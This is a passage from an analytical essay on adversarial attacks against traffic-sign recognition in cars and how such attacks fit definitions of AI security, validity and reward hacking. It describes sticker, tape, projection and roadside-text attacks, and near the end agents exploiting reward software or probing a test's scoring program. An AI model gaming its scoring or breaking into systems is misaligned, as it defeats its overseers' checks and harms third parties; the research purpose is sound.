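| Faster R-CNN | Poster | 189 of 220 frames (85.9%) | 84 of 209 frames (40.2%) |
| Faster R-CNN | Stickers | 146 of 248 frames (58.9%) | 47 of 249 frames (18.9%) |

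The YOLO results answer the Illinois group's doubts about stickers that cover only part of a sign. But an attacker would not normally know which detector a car uses, so the Faster R-CNN results are a better guide to attacks on real cars. In those tests, the stickers made the detector miss the sign in fewer than one outdoor frame in five.

Even that figure may be too high, because the researchers give no count for an unaltered sign filmed in the same way. In the Illinois group's three drive-by tests, Faster R-CNN missed the ordinary stop sign in 214 of 551 frames, or about 39 percent. Song and colleagues also used a version that reported objects only at a confidence of 80 percent or more, which makes misses more likely.

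Song and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only the detectors, not the system that controls a vehicle. YOLO recognized the sign in some frames, but they expected a real car to base its decisions on most frames. Later tests suggest that several commercially available cars don't work this way, because they remember a sign after seeing it briefly.

They also tried the reverse attack, using stickers to make a detector find a sign where there is none. When they put several stickers on a cupboard and an office wall, YOLO detected stop signs in 25 to 79 percent of frames, from no more than 10 feet away. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) reports both kinds of attack on a newer version of YOLO and on Faster R-CNN, and applies them to other objects, such as cars and traffic lights.

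### Why not knock the sign over?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked why anyone would bother with such an attack. Someone who wants cars to crash at an intersection can put a bag over the stop sign, cover it with a picture of another sign, or knock it over. These methods require no knowledge of machine learning and work from any angle and in any light. Designers of self-driving cars have to prepare for missing signs anyway, because the wind blows signs over and some intersections lack signs they should have. They also have to prepare for pedestrians with road signs printed on their shirts.

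Gilmer and colleagues mainly criticized research on defenses, which usually assumed that an attacker could make only tiny changes to an image. They could not find a realistic attack that required changes invisible to people. They accepted that a subtle change might be easier to deny or take longer to discover, but an attacker who can't make a subtle change can still make an obvious one. They also questioned the value of a classifier that resists tiny changes but reads ordinary signs less accurately.

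Their objection is convincing for an attacker who only wants a car to miss a stop sign once. For other attacks, its force depends partly on how people nearby respond. Human drivers also miss a sign that has been removed, so someone will probably report it. If people can still read an altered sign, most traffic behaves normally and the sign may stay up much longer, which helps an attacker targeting a driverless car. Against a car with a driver in charge, altering the sign is less effective than removing it, because the driver can still read it and brake.

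A stored map of stop signs helps a car about equally against a missing sign and an altered sign that its detector overlooks, because in both cases the car can notice that an expected sign wasn't detected. The map helps less if the camera mistakes the altered sign for a different one, because the car then has to decide whether the map is out of date. A car that always trusted its map would ignore a new speed limit at roadworks.

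How seriously to take altered signs depends mostly on the attacker's aim. Removing a stop sign can't make a car speed up or stop on an open road. For that, the car has to misread a sign or detect one that does not exist. An ordinary fake sign might also do this, so the advantage of an adversarial pattern is that people may not realize what the car will read. False readings that persist unnoticed are therefore a stronger reason to take altered signs seriously than the stop-sign crash that researchers usually give as their example.

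### Tests on commercial systems

In *MobilBye*, Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019) tested a driver-assistance device from Mobileye, which also made the camera that Petit's group had blinded. A drone carrying a portable projector displayed a false traffic sign to a moving car, and the device classified the projection as a real sign. The researchers varied the projection's color, shape, size and speed, as well as the surrounding light.

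This is closer to spoofing than to an adversarial example, since the projection showed a traffic sign that a person might also have recognized. The attacker did not need a specially calculated pattern, which supports Gilmer and colleagues' point. The device also did not require a sign to be a solid object. This does not show how a car would respond to the false reading.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) tested speed-limit signs subtly altered with calculated patterns, without access to the target system's internal workings. The paper reports that the signs consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system in real driving conditions, and claims this was the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign classifier.

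In a test by the security company McAfee, a car also acted on the false reading. The company published the results in February 2020 as *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles*. According to The Next Web's *Some Teslas have been tricked into speeding by tape* (2020), the researchers used two inches of black tape to lengthen the middle of the "3" on a 35 mph sign. The cameras of a 2016 Tesla Model S and a 2016 Model X read the sign as 85 mph, and the cruise control accelerated toward that speed until the driver braked.

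MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* reports that both cars sped up by 50 mph. The actual increase was probably smaller, because 50 mph is the difference between the two speed limits and the driver braked.

The Drive's *Here's What's Really Going On in That Video of a Tesla* points out that the researchers looked for changes that would still let a person easily read the sign as 35. Removing the sign could not have made the car accelerate. Anyone who knows where to put the tape can also copy the attack without understanding the model. But the attack worked on a cruise control system with a driver in charge, who noticed the acceleration and stopped it.

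McAfee informed Tesla and Mobileye in September and October 2019. Neither company announced plans to change the existing system, although Mobileye said that newer versions of its camera handled such cases. In Fortune (2020), the Duke University robotics professor Missy Cummings described the problem as a weakness of the systems behind self-driving cars in general, not just Tesla's or Mobileye's. The McAfee test can't establish that the weakness is this widespread, because both cars used the same type of camera.

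### Cars that remember a sign

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, which they presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025. They borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from best-selling brands in the United States. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read 25 mph speed limit signs, including one that could read both.

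The researchers rebuilt three attacks that use stickers to hide signs: the 2018 attack by Song and colleagues, the 2019 conference version of *Seeing isn't Believing*, and a 2022 attack that had reportedly worked on an unnamed commercial car. They designed each attack for two publicly available detectors and then tried the stickers on the cars, whose software they did not know. They tested each of the 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign three times, driving at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure in sunny weather.

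In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car recognized the sign every time. In the other two, the attack succeeded in all three runs, and both times it hid the stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6 percent for attacks on models they were not designed for. The 2022 attack failed on all four cars.

Wang and colleagues then looked for an explanation in how the cars process signs. They parked a car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. They appeared to store its type and position until they passed the spot, however long that took, whereas ordinary object tracking usually keeps a detection for at most about three seconds.

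This memory changes what an attacker has to achieve. Suppose a car has *m* separate chances to detect and remember a sign as it approaches, and the attack works on each with probability *x*. If the chances are independent, then

success in hiding a real sign = *x*^*m*

success in creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − *x*)^*m*

With *x* = 0.5 and *m* = 5, the attacker hides a real sign only 3 percent of the time but creates a false one 97 percent of the time. The attack must work in all five frames to hide a sign, but in only one to create a false sign. An average over all frames would give 50 percent for both attacks, which is misleading for a car with such a memory.

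Wang and colleagues recalculated the results of the three hiding attacks using a more detailed version of this formula, in which the success rate varies with distance. They photographed printed signs outdoors and ran the pictures through publicly available detectors. The table gives the average success per frame and the calculated success against a car that remembers signs.

| Attack | Known detector: per frame | Known detector: with memory | Unknown detector: per frame | Unknown detector: with memory |
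|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| 2019 | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| 2022 | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The low figures for unknown detectors are similar to the 6.67 percent from the road tests, and Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that memory may be a major reason the attacks failed. But the road tests themselves don't show this, because the only car the attacks fooled had the memory and the only car without it resisted every attack. Other differences between the cars must matter too, and the researchers can't identify them because the manufacturers keep the software secret.

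The formula may also underestimate hiding attacks because it treats each chance to detect the sign as independent. The sign looks much the same from one moment to the next, so an attack that works at one moment will often work at the next. In the road tests, every combination of car and pattern either succeeded all three times or failed all three times, which suggests that the outcome depended more on these than on chance.

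Another problem is that a car can detect and remember a sign too late to stop for it. Against a known detector, the 2018 stickers hid the sign in almost every frame from more than 20 meters away and in 65 percent of frames between 15 and 20 meters, but in only 10 percent between 5 and 10 meters. At the braking rate used for the lidar tests (20 meters to stop from 60 km/h), a car traveling at 35 mph needs about 18 meters to stop, excluding reaction time. If it first detects the sign at 12 meters, it can't stop at the sign, but Wang's measure still counts the attack as a failure. The measure suits a dashboard display, which is what the road tests examined, better than a car that has to brake by itself.

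A car's memory makes false signs more effective. Using the 2019 attack, Wang and colleagues calculate that a false stop sign would succeed 87.6 percent of the time against a known detector and 64.2 percent against an unknown one. An attacker also can't get the same effect by knocking over a sign, so false signs seem a more serious threat than hidden signs to cars with a memory. The researchers did not test false signs on the four cars.

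They also did not test altered signs that a car reads as a different sign, as in the McAfee case. The result would depend on whether a later reading replaces the one in memory. If it does, an attacker who wants to change a speed limit has to fool the camera just before the car passes the sign. Otherwise, the car keeps its first reading, made from far away.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 percent of American cars sold with sign recognition in 2023. This estimate is too high, because it counts every car sold by five brands, although the researchers tested only one model from each of four. The tests show that a pattern that fools a public detector often fails on a car whose software the attacker doesn't know. They don't show what would happen at normal speed, in poor light, or with a driverless taxi in service, which may also use lidar and detailed maps.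 The test signs were temporary, so no map could have helped the cars recognize them.

### Written words as instructions

Some experimental driving systems plan a vehicle's path with a vision-language model, which processes pictures and text together, so words can directly influence the driving. *Vision and Language* (2026) describes an experiment with OpenEMMA, an open-source planner of this kind. The researchers gave it recorded street scenes, first without an instruction and then with one that a passenger might give a taxi driver. They put the instruction in the model's prompt and told the model to follow it unless that would be unsafe.

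*Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning in Autonomous Driving* (2026), which uses the same setup, reports that passengers' instructions measurably changed the planned path. The effect depended on their phrasing and on how clearly they referred to the scene. The paper calls this a real-world study, but the scenes were recordings, so no vehicle moved in response.

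These results matter for road signs because a vision-language model may also be able to read text in its camera images. If it does not separate the passenger's words from words in the scene, it could treat a sentence printed at the roadside as an instruction. The attacker would not have to calculate a pattern or imitate a traffic sign, although people could read the sentence too. The passenger experiments do not test this, because the researchers put the words into the prompt and told the model to treat them as a legitimate request. They are evidence that words can change a planned path, but not that a stranger can change it with a sign, in simulation or on a road.

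## How the attacks entered the idea of AI security

In their 2015 paper on research priorities, Russell and colleagues divide the problem of making AI robust into four parts:

- verification, or how to prove that a system has certain formal properties
- validity, or how to make sure that a system that meets its formal requirements does not also behave in unwanted ways
- security, or "how to prevent intentional manipulation by unauthorized parties"
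- control, or how people can keep meaningful control of a system once it is running

The paper sums up three of the parts as remarks a builder might make, such as "Did I build the right system?" for validity. It has no such remark for security, probably because someone other than the builder causes the problem.

Under this definition, a security problem requires someone to manipulate the system deliberately and without permission. The attacks on the Jeep, the lidars and the stop signs all fit. "Manipulation" is also broader than the unauthorized access in the SPY Car Act of 2015, which would not have covered a laser aimed at a lidar or a sticker on a stop sign.

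### What the 2015 priorities discuss

The dates rule that out, because the first version of the priorities appeared in January 2015, before any of these attacks became public.

The car studies of 2010 and 2011 were already public, and concern about hacked vehicles may have reached the priorities paper indirectly, through HACMS. This program of the American military research agency DARPA aimed to build software that attackers can't easily break into, and it worked on vehicles, including drones. The paper praises HACMS in its discussion of verification, but only as an example of mathematical proof applied to software.

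The printed version came out at the end of 2015, five months after the Jeep recall. It does not include the case, although there was time to add it. The "recent" flaws in its security discussion are Heartbleed and Bash, two 2014 bugs in software that much of the internet relied on. This suggests that the discussion had changed little since January.

Russell and colleagues begin their discussion of security by predicting that AI systems will make up a growing share of what attackers can target, and that attackers will probably use AI too. They then cover three kinds of research, including work to prevent ordinary software flaws. DARPA's SAFE program, for example, combined hardware and software to enforce rules about how a computer may use its data. Russell and colleagues caution that such programs can't remove every flaw, because a proof is only as good as the assumptions behind it. Another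 kind of research uses machine learning for defense, such as detecting intruders, analyzing malicious software, and finding weaknesses in other programs.

The last kind of research concerns trust. As AI systems become more complex and connected, they will have to decide which other systems to trust, perhaps based on past behavior or reputation. This research is the closest to the problem with the Jeep, whose control units accepted any well-formed message. But a reputation is useful only if the receiver knows who sent the message, and the CAN bus does not identify senders.

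The paper does not mention false sensor data or adversarial examples either, although researchers had described adversarial examples in 2013. Its authors write that their examples are far from exhaustive, so the omission doesn't show that they thought these attacks unimportant. But the paper is not evidence that any of these attacks shaped their view of security.

The 2015 paper often mentions self-driving cars, but under headings other than security. It evidently treats them mainly as machines that might make mistakes or cause disputes, and less as targets of attack. The section on law says that carmakers might get lawsuits rather than thanks even if they halved the roughly 40,000 annual American road deaths. The section on ethics considers how a car should trade off a small chance of injuring someone against near-certain and expensive damage. Cars also appear under verification, as systems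 whose safety engineers should be able to prove, and under validity, as machines that may need simplified rules for critical decisions. The section on control uses them as a test case for handing over the driving between a person and a machine.

In the paper's long-term discussion of security, Russell and colleagues write that if researchers have not solved validity and control, it may be useful to build "containers" for AI systems that could otherwise do harm. Security would then involve defending against attacks from "within" a system as well as from outside. This stretches the paper's own definition, because an AI system that its owner built and switched on is not obviously an unauthorized party.

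### What later writers used

A later text can resemble these cases without being influenced by them. Concern about cyberattacks on AI was already common before the summer of 2015. In March of that year, Stauth (2015) reported in *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy* that Thomas Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, considered basic mistakes, breakdowns and cyberattacks the most realistic risks of AI. Dietterich had commented on the priorities paper, according to its acknowledgments, so his view and the paper's are not independent.

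Stauth also mentions the $10 million that Elon Musk had given to the Future of Life Institute, the organization behind the open letter. The institute announced the first research grants from this money on July 1, 2015, three weeks before the Wired article, so public reaction to the Jeep hack can't have influenced the choice of projects.

In October 2015, Dietterich and Eric Horvitz, a former president of the association, published *Rise of Concerns about AI*, an essay on AI risks. They treat cyberattacks as a separate category of risk and warn that AI systems give attackers new ways in. The Jeep attack was famous by then, but their example is an attacker who tampers with a system's training data or with the preferences built into it. This matches the view Dietterich had expressed in March, so the Jeep attack is not needed to explain it.

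In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) deliberately set security aside to focus on accidents, which they define as unintended and harmful behavior that may result from poor design. They list security among related problems and distinguish it from abuse. They classify a criminal's attempt to fool a face recognition system as a security problem, and a criminal's training of a "smart hacker" system to break into websites as abuse. Their examples involve a cleaning robot in an office and include no hacked cars, spoofed sensors or altered road signs.

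"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" recommends the work of researchers who study "cyber-physical systems". Its main example is a mathematical proof that an aircraft collision avoidance system is correct, though readers who know about the Jeep hack might take the term to mean research on similar attacks. The paper notes that work on cyber-physical systems had not focused much on modern machine learning.

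*Concrete Problems* cites both the 2015 open letter and the priorities paper, and one of its authors, Paul Christiano, had a grant from the Future of Life Institute. Its list of work on security includes a 2016 paper by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues on black-box attacks. That paper uses digital images of traffic signs and begins with a stop sign that a model classifies as a yield sign. An altered stop sign was therefore an example in AI security research more than a year before anyone reported putting the stickers on a real one.

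The US government's October 2016 *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* treats security as a goal alongside safety. It describes attackers who contaminate training data, modify algorithms, or subtly change an object so that a system fails to identify it. Its example of the last is a prosthetic that fools face recognition, which is closer to the printed eyeglasses of Sharif and colleagues than to any attack on a car.

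In February 2017, OpenAI published *Attacking Machine Learning with Adversarial Examples*, a post for general readers. It warns that someone could use stickers or paint to make a self-driving car misread a stop sign, and refers to Papernot's paper. Evtimov and colleagues released their sticker experiments five months later, so the experiments did not give OpenAI the idea. The post may instead have influenced the experiments, which tested a danger that others had already described in almost the same words. The post also presents adversarial examples as both a security problem and a concrete problem in AI safety, two subjects that *Concrete Problems* had treated separately.

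Tegmark's popular book *Life 3.0* (2017) keeps the four-part division from the priorities paper he co-wrote. This shows that the definition lasted, but not whether the attacks influenced it.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) is mainly about people who use AI to do harm, which *Concrete Problems* calls abuse. The two texts share two authors, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt. The 2018 report also covers attacks on AI systems, and warns that adversarial examples could make self-driving cars crash. It describes a digital attack, in which a few pixels are changed in an image of a stop sign. An attacker on the road would need the physical version, which researchers had demonstrated on classifiers in 2017.

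The report also draws on computer security more generally. According to the Future of Life Institute, it recommends adopting good practices from fields with more experience of technology that can be used for both good and harm, and it lists learning from the cybersecurity community as its first topic for further research. This documents the influence of cybersecurity as a whole, which had dealt with attackers for decades before the Jeep hack.

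The sticker tests have the clearest documented influence of the cases. In July 2018, Gilmer and colleagues called the altered street sign "perhaps the most common motivating scenario" for research on adversarial examples, and cited Evtimov and colleagues as an instance. Slides by Bo Li, a member of the sticker group, in *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023), show one of the signs in the Science Museum in London.

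Much of the research motivated by the sticker attack on road signs dealt with a different kind of attack, which makes tiny changes across a whole image. Stickers make large changes to a small part of the sign. Gilmer and colleagues note that such a change counts as small only when measured by the number of pixels it affects. Many papers thus used the sign to explain why their work mattered, although they proposed defenses designed for the other kind of attack.

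The sign was therefore influential mostly as an illustration. It gave researchers a simple way to explain that an outsider could manipulate a model without breaking into a computer. The Jeep attack had a large and well-documented effect on carmakers and regulators, but no visible influence on the priorities paper or *Concrete Problems*. One reason may be that the Jeep's weaknesses were already familiar to security engineers. An AI researcher who read about the attack would have learned that cars need signed software, but little about machine learning.

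### Whether an altered sign is a security problem

An altered stop sign fits the 2015 definition of security because an unauthorized person manipulates what the car sees. But the underlying fault is arguably one of validity, because the model has learned something other than what its makers intended.

Russell and colleagues provide the tools for this argument. A proof about an AI system, they write, has the form

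if the environment satisfies *φ*, then the behavior satisfies *ψ*

where *φ* stands for the assumptions and *ψ* for the requirements. A system with such a proof can still behave badly if *φ* is false in the real world or if *ψ* is the wrong requirement. The paper treats both as failures of validity.

For a car that reads signs, *φ* might be that every stop sign looks much like those in the training photographs, and *ψ* that the car stops at every stop sign. A sticker on a sign makes *φ* false. Snow, faded paint or ordinary graffiti could do the same without an attacker, and an engineer would then call the result a design error.

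The requirement may also be wrong. Engineers can't write down exactly what makes something a stop sign, so as a substitute they train the model to label a set of photographs correctly. A model can do this well by relying on details that people ignore, and the stickers exploit those details. The priorities paper comes close to this problem in its long-term discussion of validity, on how a model's version of a human concept will hold up in radically new situations.

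*Concrete Problems* supports the same view with its account of "reward hacking", in which an AI system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. For instance, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might disable its own camera. This would have the same effect as the laser that Petit's group used to blind a camera, but without an attacker.

Amodei and colleagues call adversarial examples "just one manifestation of reward hacking". They reason that designers may use a learned model to judge how well another system is doing. If that model has errors like those of a sign classifier, the system it judges may find and exploit them. The same flaw that a vandal could use to breach security would then cause an accident.

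People who consider the sign a security problem can reply that intent still matters, because an attacker looks for errors that would almost never occur by chance. The difference shows up in how one measures the risk. Let *x* be a view of a sign, drawn from *P*, the mix of views that a car normally encounters. *L*(*x*) is 1 if the model misreads the sign and 0 if it reads it correctly. Then

ordinary risk = E[ *L*(*x*) ]

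risk under attack = E[ max *L*(*x*′) ]

where E is the average over *P*, and *x*′ ranges over all the versions of *x* that the attacker is able to produce. Ordinary risk counts an error in proportion to how often it happens. Under attack, one error within the attacker's reach is enough.

Suppose there are 10,000 ways to put stickers on a sign, and the model misreads the sign with only one of them. A vandal who places stickers at random will cause an error once in 10,000 attempts on average, but an attacker who can find that one arrangement will cause an error every time. The same arrangement may also work on every car that uses the model, while accidental errors are more likely to be scattered over different places and times. The model would get an excellent score in a test on ordinary road scenes, and the test would not reveal this danger.

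An attacker may not have to alter a sign. Gilmer and colleagues point out that detectors already misread some unaltered stop signs, and in the worst case an attacker can pick one of those. The danger at the intersection is the same as with an altered sign, but because the attacker has a harmful purpose and manipulates nothing, it is hard to say whether this is a security problem under the 2015 definition.

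The reply is right that average performance says little about what happens under attack. But the calculation depends on the search for errors, and the search does not require a hostile person. Suppose a system chooses among 10,000 possible actions according to the score that a learned model gives each one:

chosen action = the *a* with the highest *R*(*a*)

If the score *R* is far too high for one harmful action, a system that compares all 10,000 actions will choose that one every time, just as the attacker finds the one arrangement of stickers. A search by a person or a program turns a rare error into a reliable one, even if nobody intends the harm.

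Intent matters more for the choice of remedy. The police can deter a vandal, and a road crew can remove his stickers, but neither helps against a flawed scoring model. A human attacker can also study a defense and change his method after engineers fix the first weakness. But better training may help in both cases. *Concrete Problems* suggests that defenses against adversarial examples could also make a learned reward harder to exploit.

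The altered stop sign is both a validity problem and a security problem. The model's representation of a stop sign is flawed before anyone attacks it, which is a validity failure, and the attacker makes a car likely to encounter that flaw. An engineer who treats the problem only as security may guard the signs without changing the model, while one who treats it only as validity may judge the model by its average performance on normal roads and never look for the alterations an attacker would use.

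### The distinction in law and policy

Policy writers have mostly called such attacks a security problem. *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a policy paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, defines an "artificial intelligence attack" as an adversary's manipulation of a system to make it serve a malicious end. The paper describes this as a new type of cybersecurity attack, even though the weakness is in the methods behind modern AI and not in a particular piece of faulty software.

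The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes a similar distinction. Article 15 sets separate requirements for the robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. The robustness requirements cover errors, faults and inconsistencies in a system or its surroundings, while the cybersecurity requirements cover attempts by unauthorized third parties to change how a system is used, what it produces or how well it performs. Both will bind the makers of high-risk systems once the Act's delayed rules for such systems take effect.

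This wording is very close to the 2015 definition, but "unauthorized" is a common term in computer law and security, so the similarity is weak evidence that one text influenced the other.

The article names adversarial examples under cybersecurity, along with attacks that corrupt training data or ready-made model components, attacks on confidentiality, and "model flaws". The last item shows how hard it is to keep the categories apart, because a flaw comes from the developer and exists whether or not anyone attacks. The same weakness could cause a model to misread both a stop sign covered by snow and one covered by stickers calculated to fool the model, but the first error would presumably count under robustness and the second under cybersecurity.

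Article 15's definition covers the altered road sign, the best-known example of an attack on AI, but the article's obligations do not apply directly to most cars, which have their own approval rules in the EU. The Act only requires lawmakers to take its standards into account when they write new rules for AI safety components in vehicles.

### A 2025 survey of research priorities

For *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues asked specialists to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security research. They invited 515 researchers, of whom 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents rated an area's importance by whether solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. They rated its tractability by whether $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. Both scales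 run from 1 to 5, and *Expert Survey* ranks the areas by the product of the two average ratings.

The table shows some of the areas closest to the subject of outside and inside attackers. The ranks are out of the 76 areas that received enough ratings.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security among several AI agents | 4.57 | 4.00 | 8 |
| Control of AI models that people can't trust | 4.00 | 4.25 | 15 |
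| Secure storage of models and their keys | 4.50 | 3.25 | 31 |
| Strict control of access to models | 4.75 | 2.75 | 44 |
| Defense against jailbreaks and hidden instructions | 3.75 | 3.25 | 51 |
| Preventing a model from copying itself out | 4.00 | 2.75 | 58 |
| Resistance to adversarial changes in input | 3.25 | 3.00 | 65 |

Resistance to adversarial inputs, the area that the altered sign made famous, came near the bottom, but its low rank is weak evidence of how dangerous altered signs are to cars. Only four people rated the area, so a single different answer could have moved it several places. The threshold for importance also put it at a disadvantage, because a misread stop sign might kill several people but would hardly ever kill 100. And the survey focused on large language models. It listed robot safety and attacks on vision systems as separate areas, but too few people rated them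 for the researchers to rank them.

The survey gives better evidence of how broadly people now use the word "security". Its category of infrastructure security covers outside intruders and insiders at data centers, and its category of cybersecurity includes preventing a model from copying its own weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) to another computer, where the model is both the thing being protected and the threat. O'Brien and colleagues put the control of untrusted models under robustness instead, although they describe it partly as an extension of the methods organizations use against disloyal employees. The attacks from "within" that the 2015 paper left to the long term now appear in several categories, whose boundaries are no clearer than before.

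### When the AI system is the attacker

An AI system could also carry out an attack itself. Amodei and colleagues imagine an agent that finds a buffer overflow, a common type of programming error, in the software that calculates its reward, and uses it to get an extremely high score. Outside attackers use the same kind of error to break into computers. In an extension of this example, the scoring software could run on another company's computers, and the agent could break into them without anyone having told it to.

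For the company that owns those computers, this would be an ordinary security problem. An outsider with no authority over its systems would have broken into them, as Miller and Valasek did with the Jeep, and its defenses would have to work whether or not the intruder was a person.

The attackers in OpenAI's case were agents that the company itself had built, started and given a task, so they were not unauthorized parties in the usual sense. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked, and less to steal the answers. That resembles reward hacking, in which a system pursues its score in ways its designers did not intend, so it looks more like a failure of validity than of security.

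The distinction between security and abuse in *Concrete Problems* doesn't fit this case well either, because an AI system would carry out the attack without an adversary controlling it. The attack would count as an accident for the developer under the 2016 definitions, even though the other company had suffered a break-in.

The long-term passage in the 2015 priorities fits such a case better than the short definition does. Besides containers, it suggests that detecting unusual behavior could help. A rule against "unauthorized parties" would not cover such a case, because the danger would come from a program that the developer had authorized to run.
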